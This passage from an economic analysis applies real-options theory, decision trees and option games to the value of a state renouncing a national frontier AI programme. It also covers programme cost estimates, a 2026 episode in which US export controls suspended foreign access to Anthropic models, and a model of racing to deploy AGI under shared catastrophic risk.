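| Black–Scholes with estimated inputs | Industry experience | 71 | Buy the right |
| Copeland and Antikarov | The firm's own forecasts | 113 | Develop now |
| Decision tree alone | The firm's own forecasts | 300 | Develop now |
| Smith and Nau | Gas market for prices, the firm's judgement for quantity | 125 | Buy the right |

Borison prefers Smith and Nau's approach where accuracy matters. In the published version of his article (2005), he also accepts the cruder rule of using option pricing for projects that depend mostly on market risk and decision analysis for those that depend mostly on private risk.

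The spread in the table exaggerates the conflict between theories. The first two rows use the same formula and differ mainly because one values the field at $157 million and the other at $225 million. Copeland and Antikarov's method and the decision tree both start from the firm's own forecasts, but Borison discounts at 13% in one and at the risk-free rate in the other. The comparison is still a warning to a ministry, which would have to make the same choices with much less data.

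Copeland and Antikarov reply that most corporate projects have no twin in the market, so management's own estimate is the best substitute. Arnold and Shockley go further, arguing that anyone who calculates the NPV of an unlisted project already assumes that financial markets can value its cash flows. They hold that this assumption is strong enough to price an option on the project too, so anyone who rejects option pricing because the project isn't traded should also reject NPV.

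This is a good defence of the method for firms that already rely on NPV, but for a state it casts doubt on NPV as well. The conditions that Arnold and Shockley set out do not hold for a national AI programme, so its NPV and option value are both the ministry's opinion of what the programme is worth to the state, not estimates of a market price. They can still be useful if they are presented as opinion.

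Estimating the volatility is also harder than it appears in the four steps. Brandão, Dyer and Hahn (2005), in *Response to Comments*, defend a decision-tree version of Copeland and Antikarov's approach against Smith's criticism. They accept his concern about how the method estimates volatility and revise the method accordingly. They also agree that analysts should use risk-neutral values where the market information exists.

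### Narrowing the range of prices

Analysts can also accept that there is no single price and try to narrow the range. In *Beyond Arbitrage*, Cochrane and Saá-Requejo exclude implausibly good deals as well as riskless profits. They measure a deal by its Sharpe ratio, which is the expected gain above the safe return divided by the standard deviation of that gain.

The right to build pays 50 or nothing at even odds, so its expected payoff and standard deviation are both 25. At a price of 5, a buyer would expect to gain 20, or 0.8 standard deviations. If the analyst rules out prices that give a buyer or seller an expected gain above 0.5 standard deviations, the price must lie between 12.5 and 37.5, compared with 0 to 50 before. A stricter limit of 0.2 gives a range of 20 to 30.

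Thijssen's *A Stochastic Discount Factor Approach to Investment under Uncertainty* (2006) extends these limits to investment projects. Pyo's *Real Option Price Bounds in Incomplete Markets* (2007) instead builds a narrow range around a benchmark, because analysts often get an investor's risk aversion wrong when they try to specify it exactly.

Such limits are harder to justify for a state. In a financial market, an unusually good deal should attract buyers until the price rises. But no one can buy a state's right to build an AI programme, so a very good or very bad price could last. Calculating the range also requires knowing the odds, which the copying argument did not need. A ministry might still use the range as a check, and ask for an explanation of any proposed payment for renunciation that falls outside it.

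### A price for one particular holder

If the market cannot price an option, it can still be valued by what it is worth to its holder. The indifference price is the sum that would leave the holder as well off as the option does. Calculating it requires a utility function, which describes how much the holder gains from each extra unit of wealth. Under log utility, for example, every doubling of wealth brings the same gain in utility.

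A holder with log utility and wealth of 50 has an even chance of gaining 100. If s is the lowest sum for which they would sell that chance, then

ln(50 + s) = ½ ln(150) + ½ ln(50)

which gives s = √(150 × 50) − 50, or 36.6. If the same person did not yet have the chance, the most they would pay for it is b, where

½ ln(150 − b) + ½ ln(50 − b) = ln(50)

and b is 29.3. The expected gain is 50 in both cases. With wealth of 200, the two figures are 44.9 and 43.8.

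| Wealth | Lowest selling price | Highest buying price | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.6 | 29.3 | 50 |
| 200 | 44.9 | 43.8 | 50 |

Someone with little wealth will sell an uncertain gain for less than a richer person would, because the gain is large compared with what they have. They ask more as a seller than they would pay as a buyer, because owning the chance already makes them better off. A treaty that recognises each state's right to build and pays for its surrender therefore has to use the selling price. If states instead had to buy permission to build, they would offer less for the same right, and the gap between the two prices would be widest for small states.

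The circumstances in which a programme pays off can matter more than the size of the gain. Suppose a holder with logarithmic utility has wealth of 150 in a safe world and 50 in a dangerous one, and the two are equally likely. If the programme yields 100 only in the dangerous world, it works like insurance, and the holder would not sell it for less than 58.1, which is more than the expected gain of 50. If it yields 100 only in the safe world, the holder would accept 22.5. Two ministries could therefore agree on the programme's probabilities and payoffs and still name very different prices, because one sees it as protection and the other as a commercial venture.

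Grasselli (2011), in *Getting Real with Real Options*, applies indifference pricing to an investor who can choose when to invest and can hedge only part of the risk. The option to wait has value even when the investor can hedge none of the risk, so that value does not depend on replicating the option's payoff with traded assets. But it falls quickly as the investor becomes more risk-averse, especially when the project is only weakly correlated with financial markets.

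Grasselli uses exponential utility, U(x) = −e^(−γx), where γ measures aversion to risk. Under this function, the price does not depend on wealth, and buying and selling prices are the same. For a single payoff C that the holder cannot hedge, with interest at zero, the price is

p = −(1/γ) ln E[e^(−γC)]

For the right that pays 50 or nothing at even odds, p is 21.9 when γ is 0.01, 12.3 when γ is 0.05 and 6.9 when γ is 0.1. A risk-neutral holder would ask for 25.

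Henderson (2007), in *Valuing the option to invest in an incomplete market*, finds that aversion to risks the holder cannot hedge also leads to earlier investment. The holder accepts a lower investment threshold to end the uncertainty about the project's value. In some cases where the holder would wait forever under the standard model, a risk-averse holder invests, and does so sooner when volatility is higher.

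A nervous government may not have the same reason to build early. Henderson's investor receives a single payment on investing, as a small biotechnology firm does when it sells its drug technology to a larger one, and the uncertainty ends there. A state that builds a frontier AI programme has to live with the results for years. Its position seems closer to the one in work by Miao and Wang, cited by Henderson, in which risks that the holder cannot hedge may delay investment when the returns arrive over time.

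### Whose utility and whose discount rate

A firm can at least claim to act for its shareholders, although Henderson notes that a manager who bears the risk personally may choose to invest at a different time than shareholders with diversified holdings would. In a state, the minister who signs a treaty, the taxpayers who would fund the programme and the people who would live with its effects in 30 years may all have different indifference prices.

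A government should be nearly neutral towards financial risk because it can spread losses across taxpayers. If a programme loses $20 billion and 50 million taxpayers share the loss, each pays $400, which few would notice over a lifetime. Security risk cannot be spread this way, since a state that becomes unable to defend itself exposes every citizen to the whole danger. Analysts pricing renunciation should probably use a low coefficient of risk aversion (γ) for the economic part of the programme and a much higher one for the security part, because a single γ for the state would hide the difference.

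Arnold and Shockley describe how a firm would have to evaluate a project if market prices could not determine its value. Under a procedure from Grossman and Hart, each investor works out how the project would change their own utility, and managers weight the answers by each investor's share of the firm. Citizens hold no such shares, so a government would need another way to weight their answers. It could count everyone equally or give more weight to those with most to lose, but that is a political choice that option theory cannot resolve.

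Thijssen regards the choice of discount factor as the most important part of appraising an investment. An expected gain of 25 that arrives in 30 years is worth 13.8 today at a discount rate of 2% and only 3.3 at 7%. Most of the value of the right to build may lie in the distant future, so a government that discounts heavily because it expects to lose the next election could sell it for a fraction of what later governments would have asked. If a ministry's utility function already lowers the price for risk, the ministry should not also add a risk premium to the discount rate, because that would count the risk twice.

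Other states can see a market price, but they cannot easily check an indifference price, because it depends on beliefs and preferences that a government can misstate. A state that would accept 37 for its right to build has an incentive to ask for 45, and to describe its programme as insurance against danger rather than a commercial venture.

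## A staged decision tree for a national frontier AI programme

A government can fund a programme in stages. It can hire a team, see what the team achieves and then decide whether to fund the next step. Analysts represent this sequence as a decision tree, which sets out the choices and chance events in order, and solve it backwards from the last choice. The probabilities are the ministry's own estimates, because no market provides risk-neutral probabilities for a national AI programme.

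The programme in this example has three stages, and all the numbers are illustrative:

1. The state assembles a team and its first computers. This costs 10 and succeeds with a probability of 0.5.
2. The team attempts a frontier training run. This costs 30 and also succeeds with a probability of 0.5.
3. The state scales up the system and deploys it. This costs 100, and the result is worth either 320 or 40, with equal probability. The state learns which before it spends the 100.

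If stage 1 or stage 2 fails, the programme ends and the state recovers nothing. The calculation ignores discounting at first.

### Solving the tree from the end

At stage 3, the state learns whether the system will be worth 320 or 40. If it will be worth 320, the state pays 100 and gains 220. If it will be worth only 40, a state that is free to stop does so and gains nothing. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the state's position before the news arrives is worth 110. Stage 2 costs 30 and offers an even chance of reaching that position, so it is worth 55 − 30 = 25. Stage 1 costs 10 and offers an even chance of reaching stage 2, so the right to start the programme is worth 12.5 − 10 = 2.5.

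Now suppose the state's contract with its partners obliges it to build whenever the technology works. The state would then pay 100 for a system worth 180 on average, and the same steps give a value of −5 at the start.

| Point in the programme | Free to stop before stage 3 | Bound to build if the technology works |
|---|---|---|
| Before the state learns the payoff | 110 | 80 |
| Before stage 2 | 25 | 10 |
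| Before stage 1 | 2.5 | −5 |

The freedom to stop is worth the difference of 7.5. One time in eight, the government reaches stage 3 and finds that the system is worth only 40, and stopping then saves 60. This assumes that the government would actually stop, which experience in defence acquisition gives some reason to doubt.

The price of renunciation rises steeply as the programme advances. A state should accept 2.5 before it starts, 25 once its team is working, and 110 after a successful training run. The price rises because the programme has survived the steps at which it was most likely to fail, not because the state needs to recover the money already spent. Other governments that want the state to renounce its programme would therefore pay far less if they asked early.

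### How easily the value disappears

The expected net gain of 2.5 is small relative to the sums involved, since the state spends 37.5 and receives 40 on average. It has a one-in-eight chance of a net gain of 180, and otherwise loses 10 or 40.

If the chance of success at stage 2 is 0.4 instead of 0.5, that stage is worth 14 and starting the programme is worth −3. The state would not start, so the option is worth nothing. A ministry would struggle to show that the chance was 0.5 rather than 0.4, yet its advice on compensation would depend on which figure it chose.

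The table below gives the value at which each input makes the option worthless if the others stay the same. It also grades each input as measurable, boundable or a matter of judgement. Measurable inputs are observable today, and boundable ones have defensible upper and lower limits. On matters of judgement, informed people can disagree widely without either side making an obvious mistake.

| Input | In the tree | Option worthless at | Grade |
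|---|---|---|---|
| Building cost (stage 3) | 100 | 120 | Boundable |
| Duration of stages 1 and 2 | Ignored | About 1.7 years each, at a 4% discount rate | Boundable |
| Chance of reaching the frontier (stage 2) | 0.5 | About 0.45 | Judgement |
| Payoff in the good case | 320 | 300 | Commercial part boundable, security part judgement |
| Benefit in the good case from foreign or open models | 0 | 20 | Present price and quality measurable, future access judgement |

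A ministry that is unsure of the odds might pay for a study. Suppose it thinks the chance at stage 2 is either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability. If it knew which was correct before starting, it would go ahead only at 0.6, where the programme is worth 8. The right to start would then be worth 4 on average instead of 2.5, so the study is worth up to 1.5.

The decision also depends heavily on the state's attitude to risk. Under the exponential utility function used earlier, a state with a γ of 0.01 would not start this programme, because the chance of losing 10 or 40 is too high. The programme's value as insurance could outweigh that risk.

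### What the programme would cost

Chips, power and engineers all have known prices, but nobody knows how much of each a latecomer would need. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, gives one of the few itemised estimates. He prices a joint project by allies such as the EU, Canada and Australia at about $500 billion over four years, and argues that none of them could pay for it alone.

| Item | Cost over four years ($bn) |
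|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, with data centres | 275–300 |
| Subsidies and other payments to keep voters and industries on side | 80 |
| Staff, including compensation for the shares they give up | 65 |
| Buying existing AI firms | 25 |
| Rented and requisitioned computers before the data centres open | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | 3 |

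Leicht warns that his computing figures could be well off, and claims only that they are the right order of magnitude. That is precise enough to show a finance minister that the programme won't fit in a research budget, but not to value the option in the tree, which becomes worthless if stage 3 costs 20% more than expected.

Other estimates cover different things. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) cites $300 billion and ten years for a European digital industry that does not depend on foreign suppliers. Even a single training run is hard to price. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading run of 2026 will cost about $1.1 billion, but note that the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading US AI company, anticipated runs of $5–10 billion by that year.

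The largest firms' spending gives a rough upper limit. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* puts the expected capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in 2026 at more than $700 billion. Leicht's project would spend about $125 billion a year. He considers the comparison misleading because those firms also need computers to serve billions of users, which a new project would not need at first.

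Waiting may raise the cost. Reed reports that Leicht expects the price of his project to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. If the 140 the state spends to complete all three stages of the tree represents $500 billion, then $100 billion is 28 on the same scale. Adding 28 to the cost of stage 3 would make the option worthless after one six-month delay. The loss may be smaller, though, because the value of a frontier system tends to rise with its cost.

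The cost also recurs. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that AI companies must reinvest whatever they earn in the next training run to stay ahead, and that each run costs more than the last. A state that pays for stage 3 once will have a frontier system only briefly. It then faces a similar decision, so the 320 in the tree must be net of the cost of staying at the frontier.

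### When the state has to pay

In the tree, most of the spending comes at the end, after the state has learned what the system is worth, but Leicht's plan puts much of it near the beginning because the team needs its data centres before it can train a frontier model. If the state spent half of the 100 in stage 3 on data centres before the training run, stage 2 would cost 80 and the state would not start the programme, although the total cost would be the same.

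The state could recover some of its spending by selling or renting out the data centres. In this version of the tree, the programme is worth starting if the state can recover at least 43 of that 50 whenever it stops. There is a market for such computers. Leicht notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rents its Colossus cluster to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. But chips lose value as better ones appear, and a state that stopped because AI had proved disappointing would be selling when few others wanted to buy.

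Leicht expects the United States to tempt individual members of a joint project to leave, and suggests that members commit most of their money, staff and computers in advance, in a way that is hard to reverse. That might hold the coalition together, but it would also make stopping harder. In the tree, if a state that is free to stop has a 50% chance of success at stage 2, a binding commitment to build would have to raise that chance to 69% for the state to do as well.

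Christoph (2026), in *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy*, recommends the opposite. He accepts that some AI spending is best seen as an option, but points out that options have prices and expiry dates. He would have ministries make small bets in stages, each with a date for renewal or closure. This limits the losses, though Leicht would answer that a series of small bets never reaches the frontier. Leicht thinks a project that aims lower isn't worth having as protection against a cut-off. If Leicht is right about the scale needed, the cheap early stages in the tree may not exist.

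### How long it would take, and the odds

Leicht expects a first, rudimentary model within months of the first data centres opening, and thinks a frontier model might follow within about two years of the project's launch if things go well. Construction times set a lower limit on the schedule, and a ministry can compare them with those of recent data centres. The upper limit is less clear because the frontier keeps moving while the team works.

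Delay reduces the option's value even if the odds stay the same. If stages 1 and 2 take a year each and the discount rate is 4%, the value falls from 2.5 to 1.0. If they take two years each, the state should not start. A slower programme would probably also have worse odds, since a team that matched the 2026 frontier in 2030 would still be behind the 2030 frontier.

No state has attempted a programme on this scale, so there is no record from which to calculate the odds. The nearest evidence comes from firms. Leicht observes that Meta and xAI have struggled to keep up despite their wealth, and that European and Canadian firms such as Mistral and Cohere have not come close to the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues attribute Meta's trouble partly to a shortage of leading researchers. These cases suggest that money alone is not enough, but they are too few to distinguish a probability of 0.4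 from one of 0.5, and a firm can give up for commercial reasons that would not stop a government.

Experts disagree. Chatham House, a London research institute, says the EU will not become a frontier AI leader, although its members can gain some autonomy by pooling resources. It also considers fully homegrown AI economically and practically unrealistic for the UK. Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful about a joint project, partly because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But researchers who have left their home countries may not be willing to return. Leicht budgets for about seven founders, each with a guaranteed package worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

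The odds of success also depend on foreign suppliers. AI agents already write much of the code at leading companies, and Leicht reports that Anthropic limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival systems. A new project would have to work without the best tools until it had built its own. It would also have to buy most of its chips from the American company Nvidia, with the permission of the US government, which might not want the project to succeed.

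### What success would be worth

Investors' valuations roughly indicate the commercial payoff. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic's latest funding round valued it at $965 billion. This is probably close to an upper limit for a latecomer, which would have no established customers abroad and would sell mainly to its own governments at first. Current profits support a far more cautious estimate. Silicon Continent cites Anthropic's forecast of $10.9 billion in revenue and a first operating profit of about $559 million for the second quarter of 2026, but notes that the company expected to make losses again later in the year.

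The wider economic gains are harder to estimate, because a country can get many of them by using AI built elsewhere. Only the extra gain from owning a system belongs in the payoff. Christoph proposes asking what a capability would let a government demand from suppliers and other states. By that test, Switzerland's Apertus model brings little bargaining power, because its makers released it openly, leaving the country with nothing to withhold. It still gives Swiss users some independence from closed providers, and Christoph would count it as research or standard-setting.

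The security payoff has no market price, but a ministry can estimate it by describing situations in which its own system would matter, such as a conflict in which a foreign supplier withdrew its models, and asking what the state would pay to avoid each one. Officials' answers will vary, and in the tree a difference of 20 between two estimates of the good case can determine whether the option has any value.

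### Relying on foreign or open models

A state that does not build can buy access to foreign systems or download and run open-weight models. If such models would provide even 20 of the 320 in the tree's good case, the programme adds only 300 and the option is worthless. The reliability of foreign access may therefore matter as much as the cost of building.

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could withdraw that access. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public, along with a more restricted version called Mythos 5. On 12 June, according to Ghaffary and Eastland, the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter requiring US permission before any foreign national could use either model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of US export controls on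 a particular frontier model. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company responded by disabling both models for all customers.

The government worried that users could bypass the safeguards meant to keep Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic disagreed that a narrow flaw justified withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people. On 26 June the government eased some restrictions on Mythos 5, but only for selected US companies and agencies, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

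The interruption lasted 19 days, or about 5% of a year. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, so most foreign users had to use a weaker system but did not lose AI altogether. If similar suspensions happened every year, the direct loss would still be small compared with the cost of a national programme. The indirect loss could be larger, because a hospital or a defence ministry may hesitate to depend on a model that can become unavailable overnight.

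Leicht goes further, arguing that even a loyal ally cannot rely on American models because foreign users lost access as a side effect of a domestic dispute. The episode makes a cut-off more plausible, but one short suspension is weak evidence of how often the government would repeat it, and even weaker evidence of whether it would deliberately try to coerce another state.

Suppose foreign models would provide 40 of the 320 in the good case, for as long as the state has access to them. The programme is then worth starting only if the chance of permanently losing access is above one half. A ministry would need much more evidence than the June episode to support a figure that high.

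The state might also lose access to chips. Leicht thinks a US administration willing to restrict its models would hardly allow unlimited chip exports to a project meant to copy them. The programme would then be hardest to build when it was most valuable. A ministry that raises its estimate of the payoff because of the suspension should therefore also lower its estimate of the chance of success, unless it has a secure supply of chips.

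Open-weight models are a partial remedy, because a supplier cannot switch off a copy that the state already holds. Estimates of how far these models lag behind the frontier depend on the test. In late 2025 Abecassis and colleagues put the lag at three months for some capabilities, and at more than six months in their comparison of national strategies. Those figures are now a year old. Governments might stop companies from releasing the most capable open models, which would leave a state with increasingly outdated copies.

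Some researchers propose a cheaper form of insurance than a frontier programme. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues for national models that are less capable than the best American ones but always available. Ward-Jackson and McBride recommend what they call AI latency, by analogy with states that could build nuclear weapons quickly but have not. European countries would keep the engineers, data and computers needed to build an adequate model in a crisis, and would agree in advance on what counted as one. In the tree, this resembles completing stage 1 and then waiting. It also makes a frontier programme less valuable, because the state has more to fall back on if it loses access.

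### Staged AI investment by firms

Two recent papers apply staged valuation to firms that invest in AI. Kurz, Stricker and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model*, divide a firm's AI plans into milestones. They estimate the chance of reaching each milestone and its value if reached, then discount and add up the results. They try the method on one anonymous Swiss start-up that is developing software for energy trading and wants to raise CHF 15 million.

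The start-up has four milestones over two years. The first, a stable system with two customer trials under way, has an estimated 82% chance of being met. The last, which requires at least ten customers and a proprietary model in use, has a 38% chance. The firm's value under this method is CHF 100 million. It falls to CHF 77 million if every chance is 10 percentage points lower, and rises to CHF 123 million if every chance is 10 points higher. Kurz and colleagues attribute more than 60% of that range to the last milestone, but the share calculated from their own figures is about 52%.

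The central estimate equals the valuation the start-up was already seeking. Kurz and colleagues treat the match as a sign of internal consistency, but the inputs and the asking price both come from the firm's own plan. They state that a single case does not validate the method. Their method could also count gains twice. In a tree solved backwards, the value at each stage already includes the value of all later stages. Kurz and colleagues include the value of future opportunities in each milestone and then add the milestones together, so an analyst has to assign each gain to only one milestone.

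A state could still borrow a practice from the start-up's investors, who release CHF 13.5 million of the 15 million only if two trial customers have begun to pay. A parliament could similarly fund a large training run only if a smaller model first reaches a stated score on independent tests. That would make it harder for a ministry to redefine failure as progress.

The other practice concerns expert judgement. Kurz and colleagues weight each expert's opinion in proportion to

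competence × (1 − λ × conflict of interest)

where all three terms run from 0 to 1 and λ sets the penalty for a conflict. With λ at 0.5, an engineer who hopes to work on the programme and scores 0.9 for competence and 0.8 for conflict has a weight of 0.54. An outsider with scores of 0.6 and 0.1 has a weight of 0.57. The scores are themselves judgements, but others can see and challenge them. Kurz and colleagues also check whether each expert's comparisons are consistent, which does not show that they are correct. Their starting probabilities are illustrative, because nobody has yet collected enough results from AI projects to replace them.

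*Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the theoretical model mentioned earlier, uses no data from real firms. A firm can install AI fully now, run a small pilot, or wait. Next period it sees how far the technology has advanced, and a firm that ran a pilot or waited then decides whether to install. Full installation earns money at once but captures only part of later progress. A pilot earns nothing but improves the firm's ability to use whatever comes next. The rule for choosing a pilot over waiting is simple:

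cost of the pilot ≤ discounted expected increase in the value of the later decision

In one illustrative case, technology is expected to improve by 80%, and a system installed now would capture a fifth of that improvement. Full installation is then worth −0.098, waiting 0.014 and a pilot 0.117. If the installed system could capture four-fifths of the improvement, full installation would be the best choice, worth 0.358. Greater uncertainty about progress makes both pilots and waiting more valuable.

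The model assumes that the firm is risk-neutral and knows in advance how much it will learn from a pilot. It represents competition only as a fixed cost of delay, so it cannot show how a rival would react. Its author, Gaurav Tewari, works for an investment firm that specialises in AI and business software, and discloses that he may hold investments affected by the subject.

The rule for pilots applies to a state more readily than the numbers do. A small national team is worth funding if its skills would still be useful after the technology changed. Experience of running large data centres, testing models and protecting them from theft would probably remain useful, while a team that had only learned to copy one foreign model might have to start again. A moratorium that banned large training runs but allowed small ones would let the state complete stage 1 during the ban and begin stage 2 as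 soon as it ended.

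## How rivals change the value of waiting

The decision tree accounts for rivals only where their progress affects the ministry's guesses about odds and payoffs. But a state that waits for news gives its rivals time to act, and its right to build is worth less if one of them can take most of the gains first. In the original example, the right to decide next year was worth 25. If there is an even chance that a rival will have made the programme worthless by then, the right is worth 12.5.

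This calculation, like McDonald and Siegel's, treats the rival as a fixed risk. To model rivals that respond, economists use option games, which combine option pricing with game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

### Two holders of the same option

Smit and Trigeorgis give a simple example with invented figures in *Real Options: Examples and Principles of Valuation and Strategy*. Philips and Sony can each develop the same CD technology now or wait to learn more about demand. The market is worth $400 million if they develop the technology now and $600 million if they both wait. They share the market equally if they make the same choice, but if only one develops the technology now, it takes the whole $400 million. The table shows one firm's payoff in millions of dollars.

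| | Rival waits | Rival invests now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 300 | 0 |
| Firm invests now | 400 | 200 |

Investing pays more whatever the rival does, so both firms invest and earn 200 each. They would have earned 300 each by waiting.

The compensation a firm needs for promising not to build therefore depends on whether its rival also makes a promise. If both firms commit to waiting, each gains 100 and neither needs compensation. If only one renounces the technology for good, it loses 200, while the other can wait safely and its payoff rises from 200 to 600. The firm that waits could then pay the renouncing firm 300, which would leave both 100 better off than if they had raced.

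### When uncertainty keeps both sides waiting

Rivalry doesn't always lead firms to invest early. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, models two identical firms that can compete for a patent. Each can pay a fixed cost to open a laboratory, which then has the same chance of making the discovery at any moment. The first to succeed wins the patent and the other gets nothing. The patent's value follows the same random process as V in the formula for a single holder.

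There are two possible outcomes. In one, one firm starts early for fear of losing, and the other follows once the patent is worth more. In the other, both firms hold back until the patent is very valuable and then start together. Neither starts sooner, because its rival would soon respond and they would be in a race. Weeds compares the waiting firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone sprints.

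The table below applies her formulas to a laboratory that costs 100 and takes five years on average to make the discovery. The interest rate is 4%, and the patent is worth 100 today, with no expected trend in its value.

| Volatility | Situation | Patent value at which firms start | Value of each firm's right today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | One firm alone | 240 | 17 |
| 20% | Two rivals, racing | 126 and 293 | 0.7 |
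| 50% | One firm alone | 591 | 42 |
| 50% | Two rivals, racing | 167 and 446 | 8 |
| 50% | Two rivals, both waiting | 1,083 | 20 |

At a volatility of 20%, racing is the only stable outcome. The first firm starts when the patent is worth 126, barely above the 120 at which a lone laboratory would break even, and competition removes nearly all the value of waiting. At 50%, it is also stable for both firms to wait, and Weeds considers this the more reasonable outcome to expect because both do better. However, they wait longer than is best for them. If they cooperated fully, they would open one laboratory when the patent was worth about 610 and the second much later.

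The value a firm gives up by renouncing a programme depends on which outcome the parties expect. It is less than 1 for a firm that expects a race at the lower volatility, and 20 for a firm in a stable joint wait at the higher volatility.

Weeds finds that joint waiting becomes more likely as volatility or the interest rate rises, and less likely as discovery gets faster. When discovery is almost immediate, the leader invests as soon as the NPV is positive. Frontier AI seems to combine high volatility with fast progress, which have opposite effects on joint waiting, so a ministry cannot infer from uncertainty alone that its rivals will wait. The model is also harder to apply to unequal competitors. Weeds expects the more efficient of two firms to lead, and says that behaviour becomes more complicated with three or more.

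### Racing at an expected loss

In Weeds's model, a firm can lose no more than it invests. David Tan notes that earlier option games by Grenadier (2002) and by Huisman and Kort (2003) have the same limit. His paper *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (revised May 2026) removes that limit. In its model, two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a failure by either harms both.

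Let V be the value of a safe AGI, I the cost of deploying it and π the chance that it is safe. If it is unsafe, each state suffers a loss of D. The follower, meaning the state that does not deploy first, receives a share S of the value if all goes well. The expected payoffs are

Leader: L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: F = SπV − (1 − π)D

A state prefers to lead if L is greater than F. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs and so cancels out of the comparison. The states will race once V exceeds the preemption threshold:

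V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Deployment has a positive expected payoff for the leader only above a second value, which Tan calls the survival threshold:

V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Suppose I is 100, π is 0.8, D is 1,000 and the follower gets nothing. The preemption threshold is then 125 and the survival threshold is 375. Tan calls the range between them the suicide region, where a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. If V is 250, the leader expects to lose 100 and the follower 200, so each state would rather lead than follow, but both would be better off if neither deployed.

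A larger catastrophe widens this region. If D doubles to 2,000, the survival threshold rises to 625 but the preemption threshold stays at 125. Two of Tan's proofs contain algebra errors, including a wrong sign, but correcting them does not change this result. He concludes that a limited AI disaster would not stop the race merely by persuading governments that D was larger. However, such a disaster might also persuade them that AGI was less likely to be safe, which would raise the preemption threshold, to 200 if π fell to 0.5.

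Time spent on safety research narrows the region. In the model, π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the duration of the research and λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.2 a year, π reaches 0.5 after about three and a half years, and the region then runs from 200 to 1,200. After about eight years, π reaches 0.8 and the region runs from 125 to 375.

### Paying the follower

Another way to close the region is to make following more attractive. Tan suggests a treaty that shares the gains from AGI, based on a proposal for a "windfall clause". In the table, only the follower's share changes.

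| Follower's share (S) | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Width of the suicide region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 375 | 250 |
| 0.2 | 208 | 469 | 260 |
| 0.4 | 625 | 625 | 0 |

A share of 0.2 delays the race but leaves the region about as wide as before. At 0.4 the region disappears. Tan's formula for the necessary share gives the same answer:

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D) = 200 / 500 = 0.4

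He derives this formula by raising the preemption threshold to the value at which deployment is worthwhile for the two states together, which is also 625 here. The three thresholds always meet at S* because the leader and the follower each have an expected payoff of zero there, so their combined payoff is also zero.

For a state considering renunciation, S represents what it would receive if it held back and another state succeeded. This could be money, access to the system or a say in its use. But a promise of 40% would be hard to enforce if the winner became as dominant as Tan expects, so states would have to hand over assets or control in advance, or share the project itself.

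Tan's other remedy is a deposit that the leader forfeits for deploying an unsafe system. His formula requires a deposit of 2D, or 2,000 here, which he admits would be impossible to raise for a global catastrophe. The formula assumes the leader loses the deposit only if the system is unsafe, which has a probability of 20%. But he also describes a rule under which the leader would forfeit the deposit for any uncertified deployment, even if no harm followed. Under that rule, a deposit of 400 would be just as strong a deterrent to deploying without a certificate.

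### What the cancellation depends on

Tan's model does not value the option to wait, although he presents it as part of real options theory. He says that neither threshold depends on volatility or on how V changes over time, and he leaves valuing the option to later work. The thresholds compare payoffs at the moment of deployment, so they cannot show whether greater uncertainty would keep both sides waiting, as it can in Weeds's model, or what a state would lose by signing a moratorium.

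The cancellation also requires the danger to be the same whoever leads. Suppose a state thinks its own system has a 0.8 chance of being safe and its rival's has a 0.7 chance. If the loss from a catastrophe, D, is 1,000 and the follower gets no share, leading prevents an expected loss of 100. That is enough to cover the whole cost of deployment, so the preemption threshold falls to zero. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium, and it grows with D. But if the state thinks its rival's system has a 0.9 chance of being safe, the threshold rises to 250, and a larger D would make the state more willing to let the rival go first.

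Tan assumes that the follower gets almost nothing because the first AGI will give its owner overwhelming economic and military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would necessarily gain such an advantage. Open-weight models trailed the leading models by only months in late 2025, which also suggests that followers can get much of the benefit of today's systems. If that continued, S could be well above zero without any treaty. But the short lag is weak evidence about AGI, because a few months might be decisive if AGI could rapidly improve itself, and its developer would have strong reasons not to release it.

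The two states in the model are also equals, each able to deploy first. Tan argues that the cancellation would still hold with more players, since all of them would suffer the same catastrophe. That is plausible for states that could win, but a state with no chance of leading does not face the choice his formula describes.

The most important assumption is what happens if a state holds back. In Tan's comparison, if a state doesn't lead, its rival always deploys. He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that refrains from striking first expects to survive. With the same figures, the threshold for a nuclear first strike is 375 and rises with D. The danger matters there because the alternative to attacking is peace. It would also matter for AGI if a state that held back could expect its rival to do the same.

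### When danger makes restraint stable

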